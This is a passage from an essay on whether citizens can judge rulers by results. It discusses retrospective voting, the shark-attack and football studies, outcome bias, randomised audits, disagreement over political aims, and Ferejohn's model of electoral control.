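The Los Angeles voter made a mistake in attribution, which means working out how much of a result is due to the ruler and how much to luck or other people. Political scientists have studied attribution mostly through elections.

### Voting on how things went

The American political scientist V. O. Key gave the user argument its best-known modern form in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966). He held that voters are not fools, and that their main task is to appraise what a government has already done. Morris Fiorina, in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), stressed that voters need to know little to do this. They can feel the effects of an economic policy without understanding it, much as Aristotle's guest can taste a sauce without knowing the recipe. They then decide whether to keep the government based on whether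 it has left them better off.

Voters respond to results, but this shows good sense only if they can tell results the government caused from those that would have happened anyway. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, note that hundreds of studies have linked falling incomes to lost votes for the party in power, and that prominent scholars took this as a sign of voters' good sense.

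Critics such as the economist Bryan Caplan and the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubt that voters can tell good government from good luck. A voter who asks whether he is better off than four years ago compares the present with the past, but to judge the ruler he must compare it with what would have happened under someone else, which nobody has experienced. For that he would need a theory of what governments can do about wages, prices and wars, which is the kind of expertise that Fiorina's voter was supposed to do without. A post on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of Boris Yeltsin, whose approval ratings as president of Russia fell to single digits in the 1990s. Yeltsin made mistakes, but Russia also had unusually severe problems, and the writer doubts that anyone could have been very popular as president then.

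This shows that voters may learn little about a ruler from one bad year, or from one bad decade in an exceptional country. But luck varies from year to year while the ruler stays the same, so a good ruler should have more good years than a bad one. Voters might therefore recognise a good ruler from a longer record, without knowing why any particular year went well. How long a record they need depends on how much difference rulers make.

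### How many good years does it take?

Suppose that a good ruler has a good year with probability 0.6 and a bad ruler with probability 0.4, and that voters start out thinking a new ruler is equally likely to be good or bad. A good year is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under a good ruler as under a bad one, so each good year multiplies the odds that the ruler is good by 1.5, and each bad year divides them by 1.5. After *g* good years and *b* bad ones, the odds are 1.5 to the power (*g* − *b*), so only the difference between the two counts matters.

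To be 95 percent sure that the ruler is good, voters need odds of 19 to 1. Seven more good years than bad gives odds of about 17 to 1, and eight more gives about 26 to 1, so they need eight. By the same reasoning, they need eight more bad years than good to be 95 percent sure that he is bad. Under a good ruler, the surplus of good years grows by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a year on average. In roughly 4 percent of cases, a good ruler is so unlucky that voters wrongly conclude he is bad. Counting those cases, voters will wait about 37 years on average for a verdict, and few rulers last that long.

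The wait is much shorter if rulers matter more. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each good year multiplies the odds by nine, so a surplus of two is enough and the average wait is about two and a half years.

| Chance of a good year (good ruler / bad ruler) | Surplus needed for 95% confidence | Average wait | Correct verdicts after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 8 | 37 years | 65% |
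| 0.75 / 0.25 | 3 | 5.6 years | 84% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 years | 97% |

The last column shows how often voters are right if they decide after a four-year term, keeping a ruler with more good years than bad, dismissing one with more bad than good, and tossing a coin if the numbers are equal. Even in the hardest case they are right 65 percent of the time. That is modestly better than a coin toss, but it may be enough for an election. If the challenger is as likely to be good as the incumbent was at the start, voters gain by keeping any ruler who now seems more likely to be good than bad.

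A harsher sanction needs better evidence. One bad year might have been reason enough for Athenians to replace a general, but hardly to execute him. Suppose half of all generals are good, and that good generals have a good year 60 percent of the time and bad generals 40 percent of the time. A general who faced trial after one bad year would still have had a 40 percent chance of being a good one.

The example makes the voters' task easier by assuming that they know how much rulers matter and that each year's luck is independent of the last, whereas a recession can spoil two years in a row. But it also makes the task harder by having them look only at their own city. If the harvest fails everywhere, a citizen who knows how the neighbouring cities are doing can discount much of the bad luck, and so learn more from each year. To test whether real voters discount bad luck, researchers have looked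 for events that no ruler could have caused.

### Sharks and droughts

In the most famous of these events, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Most scientists then believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, and the deaths caused a panic. Resorts on the Jersey Shore were three-quarters empty in high season. President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels estimated that he lost about 3 percentage points in the four beach counties relative to the rest of the state, after adjusting for how each county had voted in 1912. They concluded that voters punish governments for pain whether or not the government caused it, and called this "blind retrospection".

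In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) studied all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, but they could not distinguish this effect from zero. When they counted every coastal county in the state as affected, one of their five estimates was statistically significant, but it was only 0.7 points. Ten tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce at least one statistically significant result about 40 percent of the time.

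Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that sharks usually sway elections. In 1916 the attacks had ruined a season's business, and people had explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Few other attacks meet those conditions. Fowler and Hall had also questioned the omission of Essex County. Achen and Bartels explained that its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which makes that year a poor baseline there. Including Essex made the estimated loss slightly larger, though less precise. Some of Fowler and Hall's alternatives were also odd, including one that counted Hudson County, a place of docks and warehouses, as a beach resort.

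Achen and Bartels argue more convincingly about New Jersey's history, but another of Fowler and Hall's tests is harder to answer. Fowler and Hall compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 cases where there had been no shark attack. They found a difference as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of the cases, and a statistically significant one in 27 percent. Achen and Bartels object that this shows only that many things influence elections, and that Fowler and Hall never say what else moved Jersey Shore voters in 1916. Both points are true, but if coastal voters often swing differently from their neighbours for reasons unrelated to sharks, the size of the 1916 swing is weak evidence that sharks caused it. More recently, *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to the attacks and the tourist trade.

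If Achen and Bartels are right about Wilson, the voters were more like the Athenian Assembly after Arginusae than like guests judging a meal, because they knew what they had lost but other people told them whom to blame. Achen and Bartels also report two cases in which nobody blamed the government and voters did not punish it.

They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished the party in power, though the size of the effect varied a great deal. This evidence is broader than the evidence from shark attacks, but later work has weakened it too. *A call for an open science approach to improve the transparency of observational research* describes a replication in which Graham, Huber and colleagues added later elections and still found the effect, but no longer found it when they allowed for lasting differences between places. They also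 rechecked a study of tornadoes and found that its main result depended on coding one variable differently from how the original article described it.

### Football on the Saturday before

Voters who punish a government after a drought may have a reason, because a government can prepare for a drought or respond to it, but they have no such reason after a football match. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (2010), Healy, Malhotra and Mo compared election results with the scores of local college teams. Science News' *Voter madness* reports that they used 62 teams and records going back to 1964. A win in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent senator, governor or president, or that person's party, an extra 1.61 percentage points. The researchers proposed that winning puts people in a good mood, which makes them think better of their government.

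Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes accepted the study's design, since the winner of a match is close to random, but suspected that its result was a fluke. If football affected votes, they reasoned, the effect should be largest where people care about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is standing again. They report in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* that none of these predictions held, and that matches in the professional league had no effect either.

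Healy's co-authors Malhotra and Mo then joined Graham and Huber, who had no stake in the original finding, and included football in the replication that covered droughts and tornadoes. The four agreed on their methods and registered them before seeing the results. The estimates shrank when they added new elections, but most were still in the original direction, and the four judged the evidence broadly supportive. Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data came from the original study, so even if the original finding was a fluke, pooling it with a few new elections would still produce estimates in the same direction. In the elections after 2006 alone, most of the estimates were in the opposite direction, and an effect as large as 1.61 points was very unlikely.

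Graham and colleagues replied that their critics gave too much weight to minor tests, and that the years 1980 to 1984 should count as new data because the original study had no betting odds for them. But Fowler and Montagnes found that the replication's plan had listed those years as part of the original sample. They are also right that only new data can show whether an old result was a fluke. Still, a decade of elections provides little data, so they can rule out the original effect more confidently than a small one.

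In a larger test, *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, Müller and Kneafsey (2021) matched Gaelic football and hurling results with Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. County teams are amateur, closely tied to their supporters, and mostly represent the same areas as the constituencies. Wins and losses made no difference to the votes of sitting members or government parties, or to what people told interviewers about the prime minister before and after 135 matches. Müller and Kneafsey allow that Irish voters may know their local politicians too well to rely on mood. They also cite Miller (2013), a study of American mayors in which winning professional teams helped incumbents more than changes in unemployment did. The case that sport sways elections is now weak, but nobody has ruled out an effect everywhere.

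Experiments leave less room for dispute about causes. In experiments by Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012), participants received payments from a simulated official and then decided whether to keep him. They let an unrelated lottery influence their decision and gave too much weight to recent payments, although they stood to earn more by avoiding both mistakes. People can therefore confuse luck with performance even in a simple game, but the studies of sport suggest that the effect on real elections is often too small to detect.

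### Four years or six months?

Real elections show more clearly how much weight people give to recent events. American presidents tend to win when the economy is growing in the election year, and what happened earlier in the term matters far less. In *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, a post on the polling company YouGov's website, Lenz (2014) puts the decisive period at about the last six months and says that Americans therefore choose their president largely "by the toss of a coin".

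Voters do care about the earlier years of a president's term, as Healy and Lenz (2014) showed with surveys and experiments in *Substituting the End for the Whole*. People said they wanted to judge a president on growth over the whole term, but they didn't have that figure to hand, so they used the state of the economy at the end instead. Patients do something similar when they judge a past colonoscopy by its worst and last moments rather than by the total pain. When Healy and Lenz provided the growth for the whole term in a form that was easy to use, people used it.

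In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, voters who look only at the last year of a four-year term judge correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who weigh all four. The difference is small because even four years provide only weak evidence. It grows if officials can arrange for the good year to come last. This is one of the easier weaknesses to correct, since a newspaper can print four years of growth in one table. Athenian jurors had less to remember because each audit covered a single year.

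### What a hurricane can reveal

Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that a sensible voter would usually take account of events the ruler did not cause, contrary to what the studies of sharks and droughts assume. No governor causes a hurricane, but the damage depends on whether somebody maintained the levees and planned the evacuation. Voters can't see how well prepared the state is until a storm hits.

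Suppose that 70 percent of incumbents and 50 percent of challengers are competent. Where there is no storm, voters learn nothing new about their incumbent and re-elect him, because he is more likely than a challenger to be competent. Where there is a storm, they see which incumbents had prepared, keep the 70 percent who had, and replace the rest. These voters make good use of what they saw, since 85 percent of officials in the next term will be competent in the places a storm hit, against 70 percent elsewhere. A researcher who found that 30 percent of incumbents lost their jobs after hurricanes might mistakenly conclude that voters blame politicians for the weather.

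The usual assumption holds in one special case, where a disaster worsens every ruler's results by the same amount. Suppose the result voters see is *θ* − *ω* + *ε*, where *θ* is the ruler's quality, *ω* is the severity of the disaster, and *ε* is luck that voters can't observe. Voters can then lower the standard they expect by exactly *ω*, and the incumbent's chances stay the same.

Ashworth and colleagues change only the formula for the result, which becomes (*θ* − *ω*)^*k* + *ε*. If *k* is 1, this is the same as before. If *k* is less than 1, a disaster widens the gap between good and bad rulers' results, so voters learn more from a bad year. With *k* at one half, for instance, the results of rulers with qualities of 4 and 1 differ by 1 in a calm year and by about 1.7 after a disaster of severity 1. If *k* is greater than 1, a disaster narrows the gap and voters learn less, perhaps because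 the storm is too violent for any preparation to help much.

New information tends to hurt an incumbent whom voters already preferred, because he would have won without it, and to help one whose challenger they preferred. So a rational electorate might punish incumbents after some disasters and reward them after others, and the average effect of disasters on votes can't by itself show whether voters are rational. Ashworth and colleagues call the case against democracy from voters' irrationality "at best premature".

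This is a good defence of the user argument, because it shows how users can learn something that nobody else could easily have told them. A restaurant's regular customers learn most about the kitchen on the night when forty people arrive at once. But the defence shows only that reacting to a disaster can be rational. To find out whether voters do react rationally, we would need to know which officials had prepared and whether they kept their jobs more often. An Indian study, whose abstract Blattman quotes, comes close to testing this. It found that voters punished the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer did so when the party responded vigorously. Even that result is hard to interpret, because responding vigorously to a flood is different from having built good drainage beforehand. An American study quoted in Bet On It's *Disastrous Voting* found that voters reward spending on relief but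 not on prevention.

Voters may also learn less from results when officials try harder. In *Accountability and Information in Elections* (2017), Ashworth and colleagues show that this happens when extra effort improves a weak official's results more than a strong one's, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

### When the judge already knows everything

Reacting to a result makes sense when it reveals something, but much less sense when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested whether results still influence people in that case. They described medical decisions and money gambles to students, gave them all the information the decision-maker had, and then told them how things had turned out. In one case, a surgeon had to decide whether to do a heart operation that carried a known risk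 of death. The students rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when the result was good. The students who were asked said they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment with about 700 people and found the bias again, even among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

These judges had what Demosthenes wanted for his jury, a full account of how the choice looked beforehand, yet the outcome still affected their verdicts. The bias therefore limits how much process-based accountability can reduce the influence of luck. Even if an audit is meant to examine only how an official decided, jurors who know that the fleet sank will probably think less of the decision to sail.

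Experts share this weakness, so Aristotle's objector could not easily use it to argue that doctors should judge doctors. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The result influenced the anaesthetists even though they knew far more about good care than a jury would. Hiding the outcome until reviewers have judged the decision would help both experts and laymen, though this is hardly possible with a famous defeat.

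### Giving voters an audit

If voters can't separate an official's work from luck, perhaps auditors can do some of that for them, as inspectors do for diners who can't see the kitchen. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the reports. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compared towns audited before the 2004 municipal elections with towns where later audits found as much corruption. Because the order was random, the two groups of mayors differed mainly in whether voters had heard about their conduct before the election. Mayors with more violations did worse when the report came out before the vote, and the effect was stronger in towns with a local radio station to spread the news.

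This looks much like how Athens divided the work between auditors and jurors. Later trials were less encouraging. For *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries and agreed in advance how to combine the results. On average, neither good nor bad news about politicians changed how people voted. In Benin, voters learned how actively their representative took part in the National Assembly compared with other members. In Brazil, they learned whether an independent auditor had rejected the mayor's accounts. Most of the teams first asked voters what they believed, then counted news as good if it exceeded those expectations and bad if it fell short.

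The two findings may not conflict. Ferraz and Finan studied official reports that a whole town could hear about on the radio and that a mayor's opponents could use against him. The later trials mostly tested non-partisan campaigns of the kind a charity might run, which gave voters information their neighbours might never discuss. Dunning and colleagues coordinated several trials partly because journals tend to publish striking results, so the trials' average result is a better guide to what such campaigns usually achieve, though a poorer one to what happens when an audit becomes a public scandal.

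Audits of this kind also solve only part of the problem. They can show that a mayor misused money or that a representative was absent, which citizens cannot easily see, but they do not estimate how the town would have fared under a different mayor. An expert who tried to estimate that would be relying on a disputed theory about causes, and voters would have to decide whether to trust him.

Another reason audits change so few votes may be that voters understand them but judge their mayor on other things. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus André Melo, who ran the Brazilian trial in the state of Pernambuco, also asked people about an imaginary mayor whose accounts the auditors had rejected. People said they would punish him severely, but similar news about their own mayor made no difference to how they voted. The researchers suggest that jobs, health services and loyalties to local political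 families mattered more to them.

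## Must people agree on what results are for?

If the Brazilian voters cared more about jobs than about their mayor's accounts, they hadn't misunderstood anything. People who know the same facts about an official can judge him differently because they want different things from him.

Aristotle's examples make it easy to overlook that people may disagree about what a result is for. A rudder is for steering, a house is for shelter and a feast is for eating, so the pilot, the householder and the guest need only judge how well each thing serves its purpose. A guest who dislikes fish can eat the lamb, but citizens who want different things from their government all have to live under the same one.

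### What is a city for?

Aristotle knew that people disagreed about this. In *Politics* III.9, two chapters before the example of the guest and the cook, he describes how oligarchs and democrats each go wrong about justice. The oligarchs reason as if people had formed the city to make money. He concedes that they would have a strong case if that were so, because someone who puts one mina into a fund of a hundred shouldn't get the same return as the partner who puts in the other ninety-nine. The democrats notice that all citizens are equally free and conclude that they should be equal in everything.

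Aristotle thinks a city exists for the good life. He argues that trade and treaties are not enough to make a city, or else the Etruscans and the Carthaginians, who had commercial agreements with each other, would have been citizens of a single city. So he thinks there is a correct answer to what a city is for, but the citizens who audit magistrates don't all accept it. An oligarch might praise a treasurer for protecting large fortunes while a democrat condemns him for it.

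In the same chapter Aristotle remarks that most people are bad judges in their own case, which is a problem for the user argument because users always judge in their own case. But he is talking about what people think they deserve, not whether they can tell how they are faring. A rich man can be right that a new tax has made him poorer. To condemn the treasurer for it, though, he must also decide whether he ought to have kept the money, and Aristotle expects him to judge that badly.

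### What measuring can't settle

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (1914 translation), Socrates asks what kind of disagreement turns people into enemies (7b–d). Two people can settle a disagreement about which of two numbers is larger by counting, about size by measuring, and about weight by using a scale. He says they become enemies when they disagree about right and wrong, the noble and the disgraceful, and good and bad.

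In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the holy as whatever the gods love. He also believes that the gods quarrel, so Socrates points out that the same act could be both holy and unholy, because it might please Zeus and anger Cronus. Defining good government as government that its users approve of creates the same problem. If the users disagree about a magistrate, he is both good and bad.

Socrates then qualifies his point by noting that people in court argue about who did wrong, what he did and when, but not about whether a wrongdoer should be punished (8b–e). This helps popular audits a little, since evidence can answer some of these questions. A treasurer on trial for theft, for example, denies that he took the money rather than defending theft. Euthyphro's own case is harder to settle with evidence. He is prosecuting his father, who tied up a labourer for killing a slave, left the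 labourer in a ditch and sent to Athens for religious advice. The labourer died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives could accept all these facts and still deny that his father committed murder.

Plato raises a deeper difficulty in the *Euthydemus* (1924 translation), where Socrates and a boy called Cleinias look for the knowledge that makes people happy (288d–292e). They decide that it must include knowing how to use things as well as how to make or acquire them. That excludes lyre-makers, who don't play, and speech-writers who can't deliver their own speeches. It also excludes generals, who hand captured cities to politicians, much as quail-hunters hand their birds to quail-keepers. The art of ruling seems to qualify, because it uses what all the other arts supply.

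When Socrates asks what ruling produces, as medicine produces health and farming produces food, he can't find an answer. Rulers might make citizens wealthy, free and united, but he and Cleinias have agreed that only knowledge is good and that these other things are neither good nor bad. Ruling must therefore make people wise and good, but then Socrates has to ask what they would be good at. Perhaps they would be good at making other people good, who would make others good in turn. Socrates compares the search to a labyrinth in which they thought they had reached the end and found themselves back near the beginning.

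The circle depends on the premise that only knowledge is good. Someone who thinks not starving is good in itself can stop at food, and Aristotle stops at the good life. Still, the passage shows why citizens can't judge a government from a list of its results alone. They also have to decide what wealth or peace is worth.

### One city, two governments

Suppose a city has lived under two governments, and everyone agrees on how each performed. On a scale from 0 to 10, government A scores 8 for income and 4 for safety, and government B scores 5 for income and 6 for safety. Each citizen gives safety a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and income a weight of 1 − *w*. The total for A is then 8(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 8 − 4*w*, and the total for B is 5(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 5 + *w*. B's total is higher when *w* is greater than 0.6.

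| Weight on safety | Government A | Government B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.3 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.8 | B |

A shopkeeper with a weight of 0.3 and a night watchman with a weight of 0.8 will vote for different governments, though neither has made a mistake about the facts. Both already have all the information about the two governments, so information can't resolve their disagreement.

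Aristotle might object to weighing different goods against each other. In *Politics* III.12 he argues that if enough height could outweigh some amount of virtue, then every good would be comparable with every other, which he thinks is plainly false. But people trade safety for income when they take a dangerous job because it pays well, so they must have at least rough weights for those two. If Aristotle is right about other goods, disagreements over them will be even harder to settle, because nobody could propose a compromise weight.

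### Where the shoe pinches

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that citizens could judge a government without first agreeing on an ideal one. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared the citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", though the shoemaker may be the best judge of how to fix it. This is more modest than Aristotle's claim about the guest, since the wearer only reports the trouble. It is also hard to deny, because people can tell that a shoe hurts without having a theory of footwear.

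Dewey was answering people who wanted experts to govern. As Festenstein explains in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, Dewey thought such experts would fail by their own standard, which was to serve the public's needs. If nobody could contradict them, they would gradually lose touch with those needs.

Dewey also held that people revise their ends through experience. Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, describes Dewey's test of a political decision as whether people across society would be satisfied with it after living with it and thinking it over with good information. Dewey's example of a revised end was freedom. In the late eighteenth century, people who had suffered under overbearing kings took freedom to mean that the government left them alone. By the end of the nineteenth century, workers had more to fear from the market than from kings,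 and reformers began to argue that freedom required the government to step in.

Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage, which Americans opposed by 60 to 31 percent in 2004 and supported by 61 to 31 percent in 2019. The arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s, so Fuerstein credits the experience of living alongside openly gay people as they gained more rights. On this account, the shopkeeper and the watchman might come to agree after a few more years under each government.

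Fuerstein calls this only a suggestive story, and the timing doesn't fit the simplest version of it. Supporters became as numerous as opponents in about 2011, when only a few states allowed same-sex couples to marry, so most people who had changed their minds had not yet lived under the law they now supported. Knowing gay friends and relatives may have mattered more. Experience also doesn't always lead people to agree. Festenstein points out that Dewey expected some conflicts between values to last, and thought people could only make the best available adjustment between them.

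A more serious worry is that most people can be satisfied while a few are suffering. If an audit in 2004 had asked citizens whether they were content with the marriage laws, most would have said yes. Dewey can answer that the laws failed his test, because he wanted to know whether people in every part of society would be satisfied. He also warned, according to Festenstein, that privileged groups tend to blame suffering people for their own misery. But on election day, voters can count only the satisfaction people feel by then.

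Average scores can hide the same problem. Government A's 8 for income might be 9 for four-fifths of the citizens and 4 for the rest. If everyone scores 5 for income under B, and each government's safety score is the same for every citizen, the poorer fifth are better off under B in both respects, and no choice of weights would make them prefer A. The majority will still outvote them if it cares mainly about income. The poorer fifth may want exactly what everyone else wants but get worse results under A, and the vote count doesn't show this.

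### Can citizens choose the aims and experts the means?

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, wants citizens to choose society's aims and legislators and experts to work out how to achieve them. He doubts that most voters know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist (*Values Only Voting*, Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, 2017), but he sees no comparable expertise about aims. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he allows that some people may think better about aims than others, but argues that a society with many different values has no public standard for identifying them. If the state gave some people more power anyway, it would be openly favouring their interests. Citizens must also decide how to trade one aim against another, which keeps them "in the driver's seat".

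In the example, citizens would vote on the weight to give safety. If the majority chose 0.5, government A would have served the city's aims better than B. The watchman could accept that and still think the city had chosen badly. Voting on the weight is an advance because it replaces a dispute about aims with asking whether officials did what the citizens asked. It also makes citizens less like a dinner guest and more like Plato's flute-player, who orders the flute he wants.

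The division works best when people care only about reaching the end. Passengers on a plane all want to land safely at the same airport, and they gladly leave the flying to the pilot. In politics, however, means and ends "blur in practice", as the blog Interfluidity (2024) remarks. A government can make streets safer by installing lamps, hiring police or locking up suspects without trial. People who fully agree on the value of safety may still disagree about detention without trial. Christiano can reply that citizens also choose the constraints officials must respect, so they could rule out such detention in advance. But they can't foresee every method, and may discover what they object to only when an official tries it.

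Experts also have to choose how to measure progress towards an aim, and their choice can change the verdict. Suppose they first measured safety by crimes reported to the police, and then switched to injuries treated in hospital. Government A still scores 4, but B's score falls from 6 to 5. B now wins only if safety has a weight above 0.75. A city that gave safety a weight of 0.7 would have preferred B on the old measure and would prefer A on the new one, although neither the citizens' aims nor the governments' conduct had changed. Fuerstein makes a similar complaint about economists who measure success by growth and give little attention to dignity, power and the sense of purpose that people get from work. Someone who has lost a job may notice these omissions more readily than an economist would.

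Christiano originally thought it was enough for citizens to choose the aims and for officials actually to pursue them, whether or not anyone could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are doing so, and some way to respond if they aren't. Christiano thinks citizens can get this without becoming experts, because rival parties and researchers have reasons to raise the alarm when a government relies on bad science. This is plausible, but it means that citizens rely on one group of experts to expose another, and less on their own experience as users. These warnings also don't help everyone equally. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, accepts that richer and better-educated citizens tend to know more about politics, and that politicians tend to pay more attention to them.

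Letting a majority choose the aims also puts minorities at risk. Christiano therefore denies that a majority has the authority to choose aims that violate people's equal rights. He also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright's account of how Black citizens lost much of the public funding for their education after southern US states took away their vote in the late nineteenth century. Much of that funding came back soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. For decades, these citizens had no say in the aims of government, and they couldn't use what they knew about its results to remove anybody from office.

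### Do people agree about failure?

People who can't agree on what a good government would do may still agree that a terrible one has failed, since few citizens want famine, defeat in war or rulers who plunder the treasury. Fuerstein describes how the philosopher David Estlund builds on this idea by judging political systems on how well they avoid war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemics and genocide. Estlund thinks anyone with a reasonable view of life would count these as serious harms.

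This is probably the best answer to the problem of ends, because it asks people to agree on very little. It also suits the user argument, since a citizen needs no training to know that he is starving. Some evidence suggests that democracies do well by this standard. Christiano, reviewing the research, says that they tend not to fight one another, that they protect basic human rights much better than other governments do, and that they have avoided famine in places that used to suffer from it. Democracies differ from other countries in many ways, so voting may not fully explain these results, but politicians who expect hungry people to vote have an obvious reason to keep them fed.

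The agreement is narrower than the list suggests. Estlund admits that reasonable people dispute whether a particular war is justified, and the Athenians voted for the expedition to Sicily because many of them wanted it. People who agree that an epidemic is terrible may disagree about how long to close the schools, which is again a question of how much weight to give each goal. In most elections, both candidates are likely to avoid famine. Fuerstein adds that if avoiding disasters is all that matters, a capable elite might do it as well as a democracy.

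### When people disagree about the facts

In the example of the two governments, citizens agreed on the scores. Real voters often don't, and their disagreements tend to follow party lines. Larry Bartels, in *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002), examined Americans' answers to a 1988 survey question about how inflation had changed during Ronald Reagan's eight years as president. Inflation had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent, but more than half of the strong Democrats said it had got worse, and only 8 percent said it had got much better.

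This is troubling for the user argument because inflation is one of the results that people experience most directly, since everyone buys groceries. Some respondents may have confused inflation with high prices, which had kept rising. But Republicans paid the same prices and were much more likely to say that inflation had improved.

Some of these people may have known better than they said. John Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some participants small payments for correct answers to questions of this kind. The payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent. This suggests that many partisans had been giving answers that favored their side, and that many others had been guessing. But Erik Peterson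 and Shanto Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, found that wide gaps remained even among people they paid to be accurate, so some partisans probably do believe different things.

Sceptics about democracy argue that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to get the facts right and may simply enjoy supporting their side. Christiano presents this argument in order to reject it, replying that people also care about the common good and want to do their fair share towards it. Both motives are probably real, and a voter can have both. But if some voters give A a 2 for safety instead of a 4, A's total at equal weights falls from 6 to 5 and B wins with 5.5, so two citizens with the same values would reach opposite verdicts.

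### Which verdicts survive?

Suppose the city also once had a third government, C, which scored 2 for income and 1 for safety. A and B both beat C on each count, so the shopkeeper and the watchman should agree that C was the worst, whatever weights they use. Even a loyal supporter who added two points to each of C's scores would have to rank it last. Citizens with different aims can therefore agree to remove a government that has done badly at everything they care about, provided the margin is wide enough. The exceptions will be people who benefited from it, such as friends to whom it gave public money.

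People can also agree when a case depends on a rule instead of a ranking. Rich and poor Athenians could want different things from a treasurer and still convict him of stealing. If a majority has voted for certain aims, people who voted against those aims can still judge whether an official ignored them. The watchman's report that the streets have become dangerous is useful evidence even to a shopkeeper who cares more about income, though neither of them can tell from it which government to prefer.

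The choice between A and B is different. Citizens can settle it by voting, and Christiano argues that the losers have a reason to accept the result because the vote treated them as equals. But the losers have no reason to think that the majority judged better than they did, so the user argument can't justify the majority's choice. Aristotle's objector can't show that experts should make the choice either. An economist may know exactly how A affected incomes, but that doesn't qualify her to tell the watchman to give safety a weight of less than 0.6.

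## How do expert officials behave when they are judged by results?

Aristotle's guest judges the meal after it is cooked, but a cook who expects to be judged may cook differently. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here, the citizens) gives a job to an agent (the official) who knows more about it and may want different things. Citizens can see how things turned out, but not how hard the official worked or what he knew when he made his choices.

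Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, explain that holding officials to account can help citizens replace bad officials with better ones and give those in office a reason to do well. But citizens who know less than an official may sometimes reward the wrong decision, and then expecting to be judged by them makes the official govern worse.

### How high should voters set the bar?

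*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) gives the simplest model of this problem. Voters ignore promises, keep the official if results reach a threshold, and replace him otherwise. All politicians have the same abilities and aims, so voters can't gain by finding a better one, and the election matters only because the official could lose his job. The official sees how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. The result is his effort multiplied by the conditions.

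Suppose conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and another term is worth 10 units of effort to the official. If the threshold is 5 and conditions are 0.8, he needs 5/0.8 = 6.25 units of effort to keep his job, so he makes the effort. If conditions are 0.4, he needs 12.5 units, which is more than the job is worth, so he does nothing.

| Threshold | Chance that the official tries | Average result |
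|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the official nearly always tries, but he does only the little he needs to. With a threshold of 9, he gives up unless conditions are excellent. At 0 or 10, he has no reason to work at all. Voters do best with a threshold of 5, even though half of all officials then lose their jobs, all of them after meeting poor conditions. If voters made allowances for conditions they couldn't see, every official would claim to have had bad luck.

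The value of another term depends on how hard the job will be to keep later, though the example treats it as fixed. Ferejohn overlooked this when he concluded that the best threshold stays the same from term to term. Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected the mistake in a comment on his article. Voters do better if they start out demanding and become more lenient, because an official will work harder now for a job that he expects to keep easily. In a case like the one above, where an official who loses never returns, his chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and rises towards about 68 percent. A city that lets nobody hold the same post twice can't offer this reward and has to rely more on punishment.

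Ferejohn's result also depends on voters acting together. Suppose there are three citizens, each of whom will support the official only if he personally receives 4 units of benefit. The official needs two votes, so he serves two of them and gives the third nothing. The third would do better to ask for 3, and then the others have to lower their demands too. They keep undercutting one another until nobody asks for anything and the official does no work. Real voters don't undercut one another so systematically, but politicians do favour groups that demand little for their support.

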